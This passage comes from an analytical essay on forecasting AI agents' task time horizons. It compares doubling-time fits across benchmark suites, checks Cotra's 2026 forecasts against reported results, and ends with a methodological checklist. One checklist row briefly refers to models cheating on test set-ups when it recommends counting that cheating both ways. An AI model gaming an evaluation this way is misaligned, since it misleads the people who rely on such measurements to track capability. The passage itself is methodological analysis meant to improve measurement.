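| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 442 days | February 2027 | 48 hours |
| Since 2024, TH1 | 109 days | 542 days | May 2027 | 32 hours |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days | 651 days | September 2027 | 24 hours |
| Since 2023, TH1 | 165 days | 820 days | February 2028 | 18 hours |
| Since 2019, TH1 | 196 days | 974 days | July 2028 | 15 hours |

All rows start from 320 minutes to isolate the effect of the slope. Starting from the TH1 horizon of 289 minutes would add only 24 days to the wait at a doubling time of 165 days.

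Switching between TH1 and TH1.1 moves the date by 169 days for models since 2023 and by about 100 for models since 2024. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 shifts the date by 278 days on TH1 and 209 on TH1.1. The first and fourth rows differ by 378 days. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, the start date accounts for nearly two thirds of that difference and the suite for the rest.

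Noise in the starting point also affects the forecast. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which at 131 days per doubling puts the date anywhere from April 2027 to January 2028. Starting from the fitted line instead of the latest record reduces the effect of this noise.

A horizon of 167 hours may also be hard to define. METR wants tasks that people can't easily split into independent pieces, and doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a month of software work among a team. If so, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a team would need.

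### Cotra's forecast and the record

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

If the working week that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra means 40 hours, the model had reached Cotra's 80th percentile by early September, with almost four months left in the year. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would be about 85 hours at the end of December, much closer to her March guess than to her January forecast.

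Going from 320 minutes to 40 hours in that time implies a doubling time of 97 days. In the table, the two fits that start in 2024 come closest, and the slower fits give forecasts that are far too low. Cotra's forecast was therefore too low mainly because she started from the growth rate since 2019 and adjusted it only slightly. The 135-day doubling time that ryan_greenblatt had published five months earlier would have given her a forecast of about 40 hours for the end of the year.

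A forecaster who distrusted TH1.1 and used a doubling time of 165 days instead of 131 would have predicted 18 hours for September instead of 24, which is further from Astra's measured 40 hours. This comparison assumes that TH2 has the same scale as TH1.1. If TH2 stretched the scale above 320 minutes by a factor of 1.26, as TH1.1 did relative to TH1, Astra's 40 hours would be only about 26 on TH1.1, close to the 131-day forecast. Testing more models on both suites would show whether their scales match.

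The latest point, Opus 4.6, has a published value of 12 hours and a noise-corrected value of 7.6 hours. Starting from 12 hours, a doubling time of 131 days predicts 36 hours for early September, while starting from 7.6 hours with a doubling time of 89 days predicts 39. Both are close to the reported 40 hours, so one successful forecast can't show which starting value or doubling time was right. The corrected value with the 131-day doubling time predicts 23 hours, and the published value with the 89-day doubling time predicts 62.

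Cotra handled the 12-hour estimate well in March. She did not take the number literally, but she saw that Opus 4.6 could solve most of the suite's longest software tasks at least some of the time and four of them reliably. That was a good reason to abandon the January forecast, even if the fitted horizon was wrong.

The slopes in the table give forecasts of 22 to 122 hours for the end of 2026, a range of 2.5 doublings before allowing for noise. Cotra's range from the 20th to the 80th percentile covered 1.4 doublings. Doubts about the instrument were a good reason to widen the range, but not to lower the median, because errors in the instrument can hide progress as well as exaggerate it.

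A forecaster starting from Astra's 40 hours and the 3.6-month doubling time would now expect 167 hours on TH2 in April 2027. That date falls between the dates from the two fits that start in 2024.

### Checklist

The thresholds below are proposals, and a forecast over several years needs stricter ones.

| Check | Data needed | Fails if | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate better models from better test set-ups | An old and a new model, each run in the old and the new set-up | The set-up accounts for more than a tenth of the gain in doublings | The gain from each, and the curve with cheating counted both ways |
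| Re-measure old models when the test changes | At least seven models on both tests, spread over the whole curve | There is no overlap set, or the 95% interval for the stretch excludes 1 | The doubling time on each test |
| Find the range in which the test still measures | Results by task, and simulated models | The fit misses a simulated model's horizon by more than 20% | Results beyond the limit as "at least" |
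| Look for errors in the difficulty scale | Timed and estimated lengths for each task | Most tasks near the newest horizons have only estimated lengths | The slope with and without a correction for noise |
| Test the joins between benchmarks | Scores by benchmark, and a dated copy of the scale | Leaving out one group of benchmarks changes the slope by more than its standard error | The range of slopes, and the slope on a fixed set |
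| Audit what compute figures include | The source and counting rule for each estimate | Low and high estimates give growth rates more than 10% apart | The rule, and both growth rates |
| Compare the curve with an independent measure | A trend from different tasks with different scoring | One measure grows more than 1.5 times as fast as the other | Both slopes, and the shift in time between the curves |
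| Fit with the instrument's history included | All tested models, untested releases, and censored results | Another reasonable start date or choice of models moves the forecast outside its stated range, or a fit to older points misses the newest ones | The forecast date for each combination, and the suite it refers to |
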